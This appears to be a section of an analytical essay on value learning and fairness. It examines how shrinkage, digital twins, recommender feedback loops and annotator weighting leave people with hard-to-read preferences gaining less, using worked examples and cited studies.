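Shrinking Ben's ratings toward 50 is the right choice given what the learner knows. If people's real ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the errors in Ben's measured ratings have a standard deviation of about 31. Taking his answers at face value would therefore give a typical error of about 31, which is worse than the 20 the learner would get by ignoring them and guessing 50. Shrinkage reduces the typical error to about 17.

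Raj found a similar advantage when predicting people's ratings in PRISM from a reward model's scores. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced prediction error by 7.0% compared with fitting one line for everybody, and adding shrinkage brought the reduction to 8.6%. Shrinkage made the separate lines more accurate for 77% of people. It left almost everyone's predicted ranking of the answers unchanged and altered only the size of the predicted gaps between answers. The size of those gaps matters when a system adds several people's predicted ratings together, but not when it serves one person at a time.

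Shrinkage harms people who are both hard to read and unusual. If Ben's real rating is 90, the learner's estimate will average 62, which is 28 points too low. If his real rating is 50, the estimate will be right on average, so a person with ordinary tastes loses little by being hard to read.

### A precedent in the labor market

Economists studied the effects of shrinkage in the 1970s, when they asked whether employers with imperfect information could disadvantage a group of workers without being prejudiced against them. *The statistical theory of racism and sexism* (Phelps, 1972) presented an early model. An employer sees a worker's test score, which equals real skill plus random error, and pays a wage equal to the worker's expected skill given that score. This is the shrinkage formula with skill in place of utility.

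Phelps mostly assumed that the test was more reliable for Black workers than for white workers. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, found this implausible because the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students. They worked out what happens when the test is less reliable for Black workers. If both groups are equally skilled on average, Black workers with high scores earn less than white workers with the same scores, and Black workers with low scores earn more. These differences cancel out, so both groups have the same average pay, and Aigner and Cain didn't count this as discrimination between groups.

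The result changes if employers hire only the workers they expect to be most skilled. In an extreme example, the test is perfect for white workers and useless for Black workers, and a minimum wage makes it unprofitable for employers to hire anyone they don't expect to be more skilled than average. Half of the white workers get jobs and none of the Black workers do, although the two groups are equally skilled.

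A milder case works the same way. Suppose employers hire anyone whose expected skill is at least one standard deviation above average, a level that about 16% of people in each group actually reach. If reliability is 0.9, employers hire about 15% of a group. If it is 0.3, they hire only about 3%, because shrinkage pulls their estimates toward the average and few of them reach that level.

This depends on employers knowing how noisy the test is. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models a selector who doesn't know, and so takes every score at face value. In the milder example, this selector would hire 17% of the first group and 29% of the second, because the second group's larger errors push more people over the bar. So noise can hurt or help a group, depending on how the selector handles it.

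Aigner and Cain doubted that models of this kind explained most labor market discrimination. They considered a version in which employers also dislike uncertainty and pay less when a test leaves them less sure of a worker's skill, and found the effect probably too small to explain actual pay gaps. Employers who mind uncertainty less would bid up the wages of underpaid workers, and a large pay gap would create demand for better tests. Employers can also see how skilled workers are after hiring them.

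These pressures seem weaker for value learners. A company has a commercial reason to learn its paying customers' preferences accurately, but much less reason to learn those of other stakeholders. And when a system picks a disappointing option for someone, it may never receive feedback about it.

### Digital twins and the pull of the default

A digital twin is a language model meant to answer questions as one particular person would. Twins are a good test of how much better a learner can do than guessing the average answer when it has a lot of evidence about somebody. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 500 questions from each of 2,058 Americans. The questions covered personality, reasoning and money, among other topics, and took each person nearly two and a half hours. When people repeated some of the tasks a few weeks later, their new answers matched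 their old ones with an average accuracy of 82%, so even a very good twin would make some mistakes.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to 19 new studies. They had GPT-4.1 read each person's earlier answers and respond to the new questions on that person's behalf. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. An accuracy of 1 is a perfect match, and an answer that is off by one point on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

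| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers barely improved accuracy over demographics, and the difference was not statistically significant. They improved correlation more, which measures how well the model predicts who will score higher than whom. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but this didn't help much. The highest correlation for any version was 0.232.

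The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues interpret this as too much shrinkage toward the model's default answers. But correct shrinkage also reduces variation, so low variation alone doesn't show that there was too much. When predictions correlate at 0.2 with people's answers, squared error is smallest if the predictions vary only a fifth as much as the answers. People's answers also contain noise that a twin need not reproduce.

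A clearer problem is that when the model can't infer a person's views, the twin's answers shrink toward the model's own default, which differs from the average American's answers. The twins' average answer differed significantly from the human average on 105 outcomes. For example, the twins' answers showed more trust and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than people's did.

The evidence was probably also weak. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on as many as 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict, and gave it the same 500 answers about each person. The correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers still stayed below 0.29. Someone's answers to hours of questions about her personality and reasoning may not reveal much about how she will respond to something new.

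Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The study wasn't designed to test this, and at least two explanations have little to do with how well the model reads individuals. Someone with moderate views gives answers near the middle of the scale, so a model that always answers near the middle will match her well. The twins also answered questions with correct answers almost perfectly, so their default answers may be closer to an educated person's. Yang's comparison of reward models with opinion surveys found nearly the opposite pattern for income and education, but its measure was also biased, toward groups with spread-out answers.

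Whatever the cause, this is only a difference in accuracy. The twins didn't make choices for anyone, so the study can't show that educated or richer people would have gained more from such choices.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), a German study, had more encouraging results. It built twins of 500 people from a long-running household survey, with up to 766 answers per person, and tested them on 183 other questions. The best correlation was 0.59, three times the American figure. In one comparison, giving the model personal information raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the American study. But while Peng and colleagues tested their twins in new studies, the German study split questions from the same survey at random into personal information and test questions, so some answers may have been easy to work out from others.

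Two of the three German models also gave answers that varied about as much as people's. This could reflect less shrinkage, or it could reflect errors added by the model. Qwen 3's answers varied 99% as much as people's on average but correlated with them at only 0.43, so much of the variation didn't match people's. The effect of extra personal data on accuracy is more informative. It raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of questions and by 2.2 on the easiest. The hard questions were those on which a model with no personal information did worst, typically because people's answers departed from the usual one. Shrinkage would be expected to do the most harm on these questions.

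Other studies also find that models do best with people near the middle. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), twins' answers about trust in health care clustered more tightly around the center than people's did. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave four older models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. On a five-point scale for openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.5, but its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The typical person in the sample scored 4.25, so a model that assumes everyone is open will do well on average and badly for anyone who isn't. Reading the posts also didn't consistently make the models more accurate, so a low average error is poor evidence that a system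 has learned anything about the individual.

### From a worse estimate to a smaller gain

A hypothetical example shows how a difference in accuracy can become a difference in benefit. A learner chooses from many options. Ana's and Ben's real utilities for these options each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an option picked at random would give each of them 0 on average. As before, ρ is 0.9 for Ana and 0.3 for Ben.

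First, suppose Ana and Ben have separate learners, each of which picks the option with the highest estimate. If the estimates are correctly shrunk, an option estimated at 2 is worth 2 on average. But estimates based on weak evidence rarely get that high, because their standard deviation is √ρ, which is 0.95 for Ana and 0.55 for Ben. Let k be the selection pressure, the number of standard deviations by which the winning option's score exceeds the average. It is about 1.5 for the best of 10 options and 2.5 for the best of 100. Ana then gains 0.95k and Ben gains 0.55k. Ben gains less even though nobody is competing with him, because his learner is worse at finding what he likes.

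Now suppose that one learner has to pick a single option for both of them, such as the rules for a shared office. It adds their estimates with equal weight to get a total score S, and picks the option with the highest S. A person's expected gain is

gain = k × (covariance of the person's utility with S) / (standard deviation of S).

Each estimate is ρ times the sum of the real utility and an error, so its covariance with the real utility is ρ. If Ana's and Ben's utilities are unrelated, and so are their errors, each person's utility covaries with S only through that person's own estimate. The covariances are therefore 0.9 and 0.3. The variances of the two estimates are also 0.9 and 0.3, so S has a variance of 1.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.10. This gives

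Ana's gain = k × 0.9 / 1.10 = 0.82k

Ben's gain = k × 0.3 / 1.10 = 0.27k.

Each person's gain is proportional to ρ, so Ana gains three times as much as Ben. With separate learners, she gained only 1.7 times as much. Sharing a learner raises the ratio because Ben's weaker evidence reduces his gain in two ways: the learner's estimate of his preferences is less accurate, and that estimate has less effect on the choice. If the learner had perfect evidence about both people's preferences, each would gain 0.71k. Ana gains slightly more than that because Ben's preferences compete less with hers.

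More options help both people but also widen the difference between their gains. With the best of 10 options, Ana gains 1.26 and Ben gains 0.42. With the best of 100, she gains 2.06 and he gains 0.69.

The learner in this example gives Ana and Ben the same formal weight, correctly accounts for how reliable its evidence is, and makes the choice with the highest expected total utility given that evidence, so it isn't biased in any ordinary sense. Any rule that picks different options, such as one that removes the shrinkage, would lower that expected total. An objection to Ben's smaller gain therefore has to rest on how benefits are distributed or on the possibility of getting better evidence.

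### When the two people disagree

Ben can end up worse off than if the learner had picked at random. Suppose his utilities correlate with Ana's at −0.5, so he tends to dislike what she likes, and the learner estimates each person's utilities separately. His own estimate contributes 0.3 to the covariance between his utility and S, as before, and Ana's contributes 0.9 × (−0.5), or −0.45. The total is −0.15, so the highest-scoring options are, on average, ones Ben dislikes. The table gives each person's gain per unit of selection pressure at different levels of agreement.

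| Correlation between their utilities | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Gain for each if both are read perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.78 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

A learner that read both people perfectly would find options that were good for both, and each would gain 0.50k despite the disagreement, so disagreement alone doesn't explain Ben's loss. With these reliabilities, Ben loses whenever the correlation is below −1/3. When he does lose, choosing from more options increases his loss, from 0.24 with the best of 10 to 0.39 with the best of 100.

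A more sophisticated learner would use the disagreement, treating Ana's enthusiasm for an option as evidence that Ben won't like it. This reduces Ben's loss from 0.16k to 0.07k, but even the best use of the available evidence can leave a hard-to-read person worse off than a random choice would.

If Ana and Ben want exactly the same thing, they benefit equally, no matter whose answers revealed it. This is probably true of much of what chatbots do, since a hard-to-read person gets accurate, well-written answers along with everyone else. The gap in benefits should be larger on topics like religion, politics or tone, where people want different things.

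People can also benefit from resembling others who are equally hard to read. If ten people have identical tastes and each one's answers have a reliability of 0.3, the average of their answers has a reliability of about 0.81, provided that their errors are independent. A learner that knows they share the same tastes can therefore read them almost as well as it reads Ana. Someone with rare tastes doesn't get this benefit because the learner has no similar people's answers to average with theirs.

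Real systems may not fit this example, which assumes that the learner knows each person's ρ and measures everyone's utility in the same unit. Comparisons alone can't provide that unit, and ordinary RLHF doesn't estimate individual utilities at all. The digital-twin correlations can't be used in the formulas because they measure how well a model ranks people on one question, while the gain from a choice depends on how well a learner ranks options for one person.

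### Interests that the objective leaves out

If Ben's ρ is zero, his answers don't affect the choice. He then gets an average outcome if his interests are unrelated to Ana's, but he can do far worse if they compete for money, space or attention, as people often do.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to interests that an objective leaves out. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine then optimizes an objective that includes only some of the attributes.

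Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If any of an omitted attribute were left, the machine could give some up to get more of an included one. They note that this may not be a bad outcome, since the lowest level of an attribute might be tolerable.

The second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing the incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's overall utility below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The result holds whichever attributes the designers leave out and however the machine searches.

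Their example is a recommender system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers include only the first two in the objective because those are easier to measure. Overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being further. Utility also eventually falls when the objective contains any other pair of the four attributes.

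The model has only one person, but its attributes can stand for different people's interests. Suppose that Ana's and Ben's outcomes, squared and added together, can't exceed 100, the same form of resource limit as in the recommender example. An equal split gives each of them about 7.1. If the objective counts only Ana, the system gives her 10 and Ben 0. Raising her outcome from 7.1 to 8 lowers Ben's by about 1.1, but raising it from 9.9 to 10 lowers his by about 1.4, a larger loss for a much smaller gain.

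Reading someone's preferences badly harms them less than leaving them out of the objective. If the objective weights Ana's and Ben's interests by their reliabilities, three to one, the same limit gives her about 9.5 and him about 3.2. He gets less than half of an equal share, but lowering his outcome to the minimum would never improve the system's score. The theorems' harshest conclusions therefore apply to stakeholders missing from the objective altogether, such as people who supplied no data and whose interests aren't reflected in anyone else's.

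They also apply only to a machine that keeps optimizing a fixed objective without limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among proposals to reduce the risk by limiting how hard a system optimizes. RLHF's penalty for straying from the chatbot's original behavior is one such limit, because it reduces the selection pressure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two other remedies. The first is to make the machine keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any improvement in a well-chosen objective is a real improvement. They acknowledge that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals so that it always includes whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees progress as long as the machine doesn't waste resources or change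 the world faster than people can react. But revising the objective would protect stakeholders only if designers noticed when someone outside it was becoming worse off, and they would find this most difficult to notice in the people whose preferences are hardest to read.

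## How recommender systems widen the difference over time

In the examples so far, a learner collects its evidence once and then acts on it. A recommender system keeps collecting evidence from people's reactions to its own suggestions, so a poor guess can worsen the evidence for later guesses. Companies have run such systems since the 1990s, which makes them a good place to look for accuracy gaps that grow on their own.

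De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) describe the loop in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. People whose tastes the system models poorly get less relevant recommendations, so they use the system less and supply less data, and its model of them stays poor. Their data can also become distorted, because people can only click on what they see. If the system never recommends Finnish tango to a fan of it, her history will contain no tango, and the system can easily infer that she isn't interested.

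When a system has little data about someone, it relies on what most people like, much as shrinkage pulls an estimate toward the average. Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend popular items whether or not the individual wants them. For example, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version of Google News often recommended entertainment news to people who had never read any.

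### Twenty rounds of simulated moviegoing

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated the loop in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*. They started with MovieLens, a public dataset of about a million ratings of 3,706 movies by 6,040 people. Men were 72% of the users and gave 75% of the ratings. In each of 20 rounds, an algorithm gave every user a list of movies, and a simulated user picked from it and was more likely to choose movies near the top. The researchers then added the picks, with simulated ratings, to that user's history.

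They tried three algorithms. One recommended the most popular movies that a user hadn't seen, and another recommended movies that people with similar ratings liked. The third, Bayesian personalized ranking, learned a numerical profile of each user and each movie. The average popularity of the recommendations rose over the rounds with all three, most steeply with Bayesian personalized ranking. The number of different movies recommended across all users kept falling.

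The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a history contains n movies with an average popularity of P, and the system adds K movies whose average popularity is higher by θ, the new average is

P + K × θ / (n + K).

Mansoury and colleagues apply this to the whole dataset, but it also works for one person, and the same recommendations distort a short history much more than a long one. Suppose the movies in someone's history average 500 ratings each, and recommendations add ten movies that average 600. The average rises to about 505 if she had 200 movies in her history, and to 533 if she had 20.

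The researchers also tracked the mix of genres in each history. Women's histories drifted further from their starting point than men's did with every algorithm, and moved toward the original mix for the whole population, which men's ratings had dominated. The difference between women's and men's histories shrank sharply. Only the record of people's tastes changed, as Mansoury and colleagues point out, but the next round of recommendations depends on that record.

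Some of this drift was inevitable because the simulated users chose movies by their position on the list, not by taste. Real people can skip movies that don't interest them, so the simulation best describes people who accept whatever the system recommends. Women also started with shorter histories, averaging 144 ratings compared with 174 for men, which may explain part of their greater drift.

### Which groups get accurate recommendations

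Research on real histories shows a less consistent pattern. *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) compared recommendation accuracy by age and gender, using data from MovieLens and listening records from the music site Last.fm. Such tests usually hide part of each person's history and check whether the algorithm ranks the hidden items highly. Accuracy differed between groups, but larger groups didn't always get more accurate recommendations.

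*Fairness in Information Access Systems*, a survey by Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), reports that the differences between men and women were statistically significant but didn't always go in the same direction. The length of people's histories didn't explain them. Training the algorithms on equal numbers of men and women reduced the differences substantially, so a shortage of similar people in the data seems to have mattered more than a shortage of data about each person.

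The survey also describes a 2017 study by Mehrotra and colleagues of a search engine that served older users better than younger ones on every measure. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared searches of similar type and difficulty, because younger people were searching for things that were harder to find. Younger people still got worse results, so the gap matters, but engineers can use the finding to decide what to improve.

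Accuracy on past data can be misleading. People mostly rate items they have already come across, so popular items are overrepresented among the ratings hidden for testing, and an algorithm that recommends them can look better than it is. In *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, Cañamares and Castells (2018) collected ratings free of the usual biases and found cases where these ratings and ordinary data gave contradictory results. Gaps between groups measured on ordinary datasets may therefore be too large or too small. Some groups are also very small, such as under-18s, who make up only about 4% of MovieLens users (Ungruh, 2025).

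### When poorly served people leave

The loop becomes stronger if badly served people leave altogether. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) model this in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. In each round, the number of users in group g becomes

next number = current number × stay(L) + newcomers,

where L is the group's average loss, a measure of how badly the system serves it, and stay(L) is the share of its members who remain. Developers then retrain the system on whoever is there, aiming for the lowest average loss.

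In their simplest example, one group wants a setting of +1 (long news summaries, for example), another wants −1 (short ones), and the system must choose a single setting for everybody. A person's loss L is the squared distance between the setting and what she wants, and her chance of staying is e^(−L). The setting with the lowest average loss is the average of what the current users want. If the groups are the same size, that setting is 0, everyone's loss is 1, and 37% of each group stays.

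The balance won't last if the two groups' interests conflict too much. For equally large and equally well-served groups, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that it is unstable if

C > m × (1 − stay) / slope.

Here C measures how much a small shift toward one group hurts the others, m is the number of groups, and slope is how fast the share of people who stay falls as loss rises. In the example, C is 4 and the right-hand side is 2 × 0.632 / 0.368, or about 3.4, so a small imbalance grows by about 10% per round at first.

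The table shows a run of this model that starts with slightly more people who want long summaries. Each group gains 1,000 newcomers per round.

| Round | Want long | Want short | Setting | Long group who stay | Short group who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,650 | 1,500 | 0.05 | 40% | 33% |
| 10 | 1,817 | 1,412 | 0.13 | 47% | 28% |
| 20 | 2,370 | 1,240 | 0.31 | 62% | 18% |
| 30 | 4,430 | 1,092 | 0.60 | 86% | 8% |

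The two groups were equally easy to read at the start, and the larger one had only a 10% lead. By round 30, almost everyone remaining in the smaller group was a newcomer who would soon leave too.

The system would be stable if everyone were quicker to leave. If the chance of staying were e^(−2L), only 14% would stay at the balance point, and an imbalance would shrink by about a third per round. Newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from each group, would dominate the data and keep correcting the imbalance. This protection disappears if newcomers resemble the people already there. De Pasquale and colleagues simulate a platform that replaces each departing user in this way. It starts with 495 people from one group, who have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation and staying, and 505 from another, who have a 50% chance. The first group dwindles to a small minority. A similar simulation in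 *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) leaves one group with 8.9% of the users. De Pasquale and colleagues keep the chances fixed, however, so their simulation models departure without any learning.

Hashimoto and colleagues also collected data from people. They trained simple autocomplete systems on tweets, varying the share written in African American English, and had Mechanical Turk workers retype tweets with the systems' help. They asked the workers whether they would keep using the system, then put the answers into the model. In a typical run with ordinary training, about 70% of the people typing tweets in African American English would stay. However, these workers didn't necessarily speak the dialect, and they lost nothing by saying they would quit.

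Live tests show that recommendations affect whether people come back, but the size of the effect varies widely. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2010 test in which Google News began to predict each reader's own interests instead of relying only on what similar readers clicked. People visited the site 14% more often. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a Pinterest test, with about 12 million users per group, in which better recommendations raised the number of active users by only about 0.1%. If most improvements resemble Pinterest's, departure widens the difference much less than in Hashimoto and colleagues' example. The effect could still be larger than average for the people the system serves worst.

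### Who gains when a live system improves

Tests on live platforms can show whether improvements mostly help the people a system already knows well. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. Taobao wanted its video feed to introduce people to new categories, but its ranking model overestimated clicks on items from unfamiliar categories by about 15%, compared with 4% on other items. According to Fan and colleagues, when the model had no relevant history for a person, it predicted that she would react like the average person who follows that category.

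They saved items that the model had scored highly for someone but that there had been no room to show, then brought back the ones from categories that person hadn't seen lately. The number of new categories people saw rose by 3.47% overall. But discovery changed by −0.03 points for the least active users, 0.47 and 1.51 for the middle groups, and 8.91 for the most active. This may be because the model can only make confident predictions about people with a substantial history. Active users also see more videos, so they had more chances to discover something, and we can't separate the two explanations from these figures.

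Holzleitner and colleagues found a smaller difference at *Aftenposten*, a Norwegian newspaper. For a month, some readers saw a page on which personal predictions made up 20% of each article's ranking score. Click rates rose by over 9% among the least active readers, 12% among moderately active readers and 21% among the most active, about whom the system had the most data.

Personalization also reduced popularity bias at *Aftenposten*, the opposite of what one might expect from Mansoury and colleagues' simulation. The newspaper had previously shown all readers the same ranking, regardless of their tastes. A recommender can therefore be biased toward popular items and still be an improvement on the system it replaced.

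Recommender systems don't always benefit active users more. *MARS* (2025) describes a system that fills out the histories of inactive users with the behavior of similar, more active ones. In a test on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, inactive users' time on the app rose by 0.728%, clearly more than the average for all users. However, the paper warns that borrowing histories could inject mainstream preferences, which would serve people with rare tastes badly.

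Together these tests support a modest version of the worry. Better technology often helped the users the system had the most data on more than others, but inactive users mostly gained or stayed about the same. None of the tests ran long enough to show differences compounding over years, so the evidence for a runaway feedback loop still comes from simulations.

### Recommenders built on language models

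Language models might weaken the loop because they can use information about a movie or book before anyone clicks on it. According to the survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), off-the-shelf models often have less popularity bias than traditional recommenders, though they may also amplify it. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned four language models on data from 85,238 readers of young-adult books. The models still recommended popular books to people who would have preferred something more obscure.

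In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) took real records of what people had consumed, cut them off at a certain date, and let recommenders that use language models fill in the rest, one period at a time. Each simulated user consumed as many items as the real person had, and the recommender then learned from the result. The gap in exposure between popular and unpopular items kept growing. In the default setting, though, users accepted every recommendation, so this simulation has the same weakness as the MovieLens one. It can also be set to mix in some of the real choices.

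Park and colleagues raise a further problem for users with few recorded choices. A language model that writes a profile of such a user may give her strong preferences that those choices don't support. It might then treat her as someone with different tastes, whereas an older recommender would usually treat her as average.

### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot has a similar loop if its developers retrain it on users' ratings. People who stop using it stop rating it, and among those who stay, some rate more often than others. If two groups of 1,000 people use a chatbot equally and are equally satisfied, but one group rates 10% of its answers and the other 2%, the first group supplies 83% of the ratings and so has most of the influence when the ratings are pooled. If half of the second group then leaves, the first group's share rises to 91%.

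Ekstrand, Das and colleagues warn that two groups with the same experience of a system may respond to it differently, so clicks or visit length could measure satisfaction better for one group than for the other. The same could be true of a thumbs-up button.

Memory creates a separate feedback loop for each person. A chatbot that keeps notes on its users will know most about those who talk to it most, and a mistaken note can reinforce itself. If a user asks one question about marathons on behalf of her brother, the chatbot may record that she is a runner and start using running examples. If she doesn't object, her silence will look like confirmation.

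But a chatbot's user, unlike a recommender's, can type what she wants instead of choosing from a list, and can correct a wrong note about her in one sentence. This helps people who are articulate and know what they want more than it helps people who aren't sure. Users' departures will also matter much less if most of a chatbot's preference data comes from hired annotators, who stay when dissatisfied users leave.

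Groups compete for influence more in a chatbot trained on pooled preferences than in a recommender. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues note that good recommendations for one person usually take nothing away from anyone else. A personalized recommender can therefore have a large accuracy gap with little competition for influence. A pooled reward model gives each answer one score for everybody, so it is much closer to the single setting in Hashimoto and colleagues' example, where a gain for one group is a loss for the other.

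### When being predictable is a disadvantage

Being easy to predict can also make a person easier to manipulate or keep engaged. De Pasquale and colleagues give a simple model in which a person's opinion is a number between 0 and 1. The system shows her content at 1 if her opinion is above 0.5 and content at 0 otherwise, and each item moves her opinion a fixed fraction of the way toward the content's position. If that fraction is a tenth, two people who start at 0.55 and 0.45 end up at 0.84 and 0.16 after ten items. Someone whose leanings the system couldn't detect would see a mixture and tend to stay nearer the middle. The model assumes that content moves opinions this way, so it illustrates the danger without measuring it.

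It also assumes that people engage with what they agree with, though De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes engage with things that offend or enrage them. Clicks can be a poor guide to value in other ways too. Holzleitner and colleagues describe an analysis by Iizuka and colleagues of a popular Japanese news app, which found that low-quality articles often attracted many clicks but that people were less likely to finish them.

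Suppose two people are both trying to stop watching gambling videos. One clicks on them nine times out of ten, and the other clicks unpredictably. A recommender that maximizes clicks will fill the first person's feed with gambling and give the second a more varied one. It predicts the first person's behavior much better, and that leaves her worse off by her own standards. Her clicks, views and time spent would all go up, so the larger gains among active users on Taobao and at *Aftenposten* could include some people like her.

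## When an unclear preference should count for less

It can be reasonable for a value learner to give less weight to people whose preferences are hard to read. Someone who asks ten people whether a dose of medicine is safe should give a pharmacist's answer more weight than a guess. And if an annotator doesn't care which of two greetings a chatbot uses, ignoring her rating does her no harm. But it is hard to tell these cases from cases where someone has a preference that the system fails to detect.

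### What the annotator is there to do

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgment, as InstructGPT's labelers did. In the evidence role, they help designers find out a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or a community's view, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive. In the authority role, they decide the matter themselves, and the paper compares them to a small legislature. They have this authority because they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents to their authority.

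Whether an inconsistent annotator should count for less depends on the annotator's role. If designers want annotators to reproduce the designers' own judgment, they can drop anyone who does it badly. If they want to establish a fact, they should favor annotators who tend to be right. But if they want to know what a community thinks, dropping the people who waver leaves them with only the views of those who don't. Annotators with authority count because of who they are, so being inconsistent doesn't reduce their weight, just as a voter who often changes her mind still has one vote.

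Developers create problems when they mix the roles. A company that recruits a representative panel and then removes people for disagreeing with its staff defeats the purpose of recruiting the panel. If it also advertises the result as the public's view, it makes the public seem responsible for the company's own choices. The paper recommends separate training pipelines for separate kinds of judgment. Designers could settle a chatbot's tone, while a representative body decides whether it should take sides in a political controversy. The same annotator's judgment might then count for little on dosages but as much as anyone's on politics.

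### The best weights for judges of a fact

When there is a fact to find, unequal weights are provably best. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members have identical objectives but differ in their ability to identify the right course of action. Suppose that X and Y are equally likely to be right, that both kinds of mistake cost the same, and that the judges err independently. A judge who is right with probability p is p / (1 − p) times as likely to say X when X is right as when Y is right, so her vote multiplies the odds on X by that number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each vote gets the weight

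ln(p / (1 − p)).

Dawid and Skene's method uses the same formula. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The formula gives the first judge enough weight to outvote the other two, so the group is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% under a simple majority vote. The weaker judges benefit even though their votes no longer affect the result, because they also want the right answer.

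That last step fails when people report their own interests. If Ana says that a warmer office suits her and Ben says that a cooler one suits him, both can be right, and her report is no evidence about what suits him. Suppose each person has one unit at stake and correctly reports which option is better for them with probability p. If Ana reports that X is better for her, it is better by one unit with probability p and worse by one unit with probability 1 − p, so her expected gain from X is 2p − 1. A system that maximizes the expected total should give her report that weight.

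| Chance that the report is right | Weight for a shared fact | Weight for the person's own interests |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.00 |

On a question of fact, one nearly perfect judge can rightly overrule 17 people who are right 60% of the time. But someone who reports her own interests nearly perfectly can't rightly overrule even five such people, because she is still reporting only one person's interests.

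The 60% report still gets only a quarter of the weight of the 90% one. This discount is shrinkage again, and it reflects uncertainty about the person's preference, not how much the person matters.

### Answers without opinions behind them

The case for going further is that some answers don't reflect any interest. Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Their first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did, which is hard to explain if people were gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that some people held fixed opinions and most of the rest answered as if by tossing a coin. If everyone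 fell into one of these two groups, the 13-in-20 figure would mean that only 30% had an opinion.

But the same figures would appear if everybody had an opinion and expressed it 77% of the time. If the two sides were equally popular, both populations would produce the same results even over three rounds of interviews. A fourth round would help distinguish them, because 26% of people in the population with the coin-tossers would give each answer twice, compared with 18% in the other. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Achen favored the view that people do have opinions, and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions.

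Freeder, Lenz and Turney's view in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019) is closer to Converse's, and they note that analyses of four-round surveys also support his view more. Using a survey from the 1970s, they averaged people's answers to four economic questions, which should cancel out much of the error from bad wording. Scores four years apart correlated at 0.88 among people who knew which presidential candidate was further left on all four issues, but at only 0.36 among those who got all four wrong. They estimate that only 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

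This is a good reason to doubt that every answer deserves full weight, but it doesn't justify weighting answers by their stability. In the same study, people who knew where the parties stood gave stable answers mainly when they agreed with their own party. Some may have cared about the issue first and chosen a party to match. Others may have adopted their party's position, and weighting by stability would give those opinions extra influence.

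Whether someone has a non-attitude also depends on the question. Converse found that one person might have firm views on race and none on foreign aid, while a neighbor was the other way round. People with opinions on all eight issues he examined, or on none, were over five times as common as chance would predict, so there is some general tendency to have opinions or lack them. Still, using a single consistency score per person would discount many people's views on subjects they care about.

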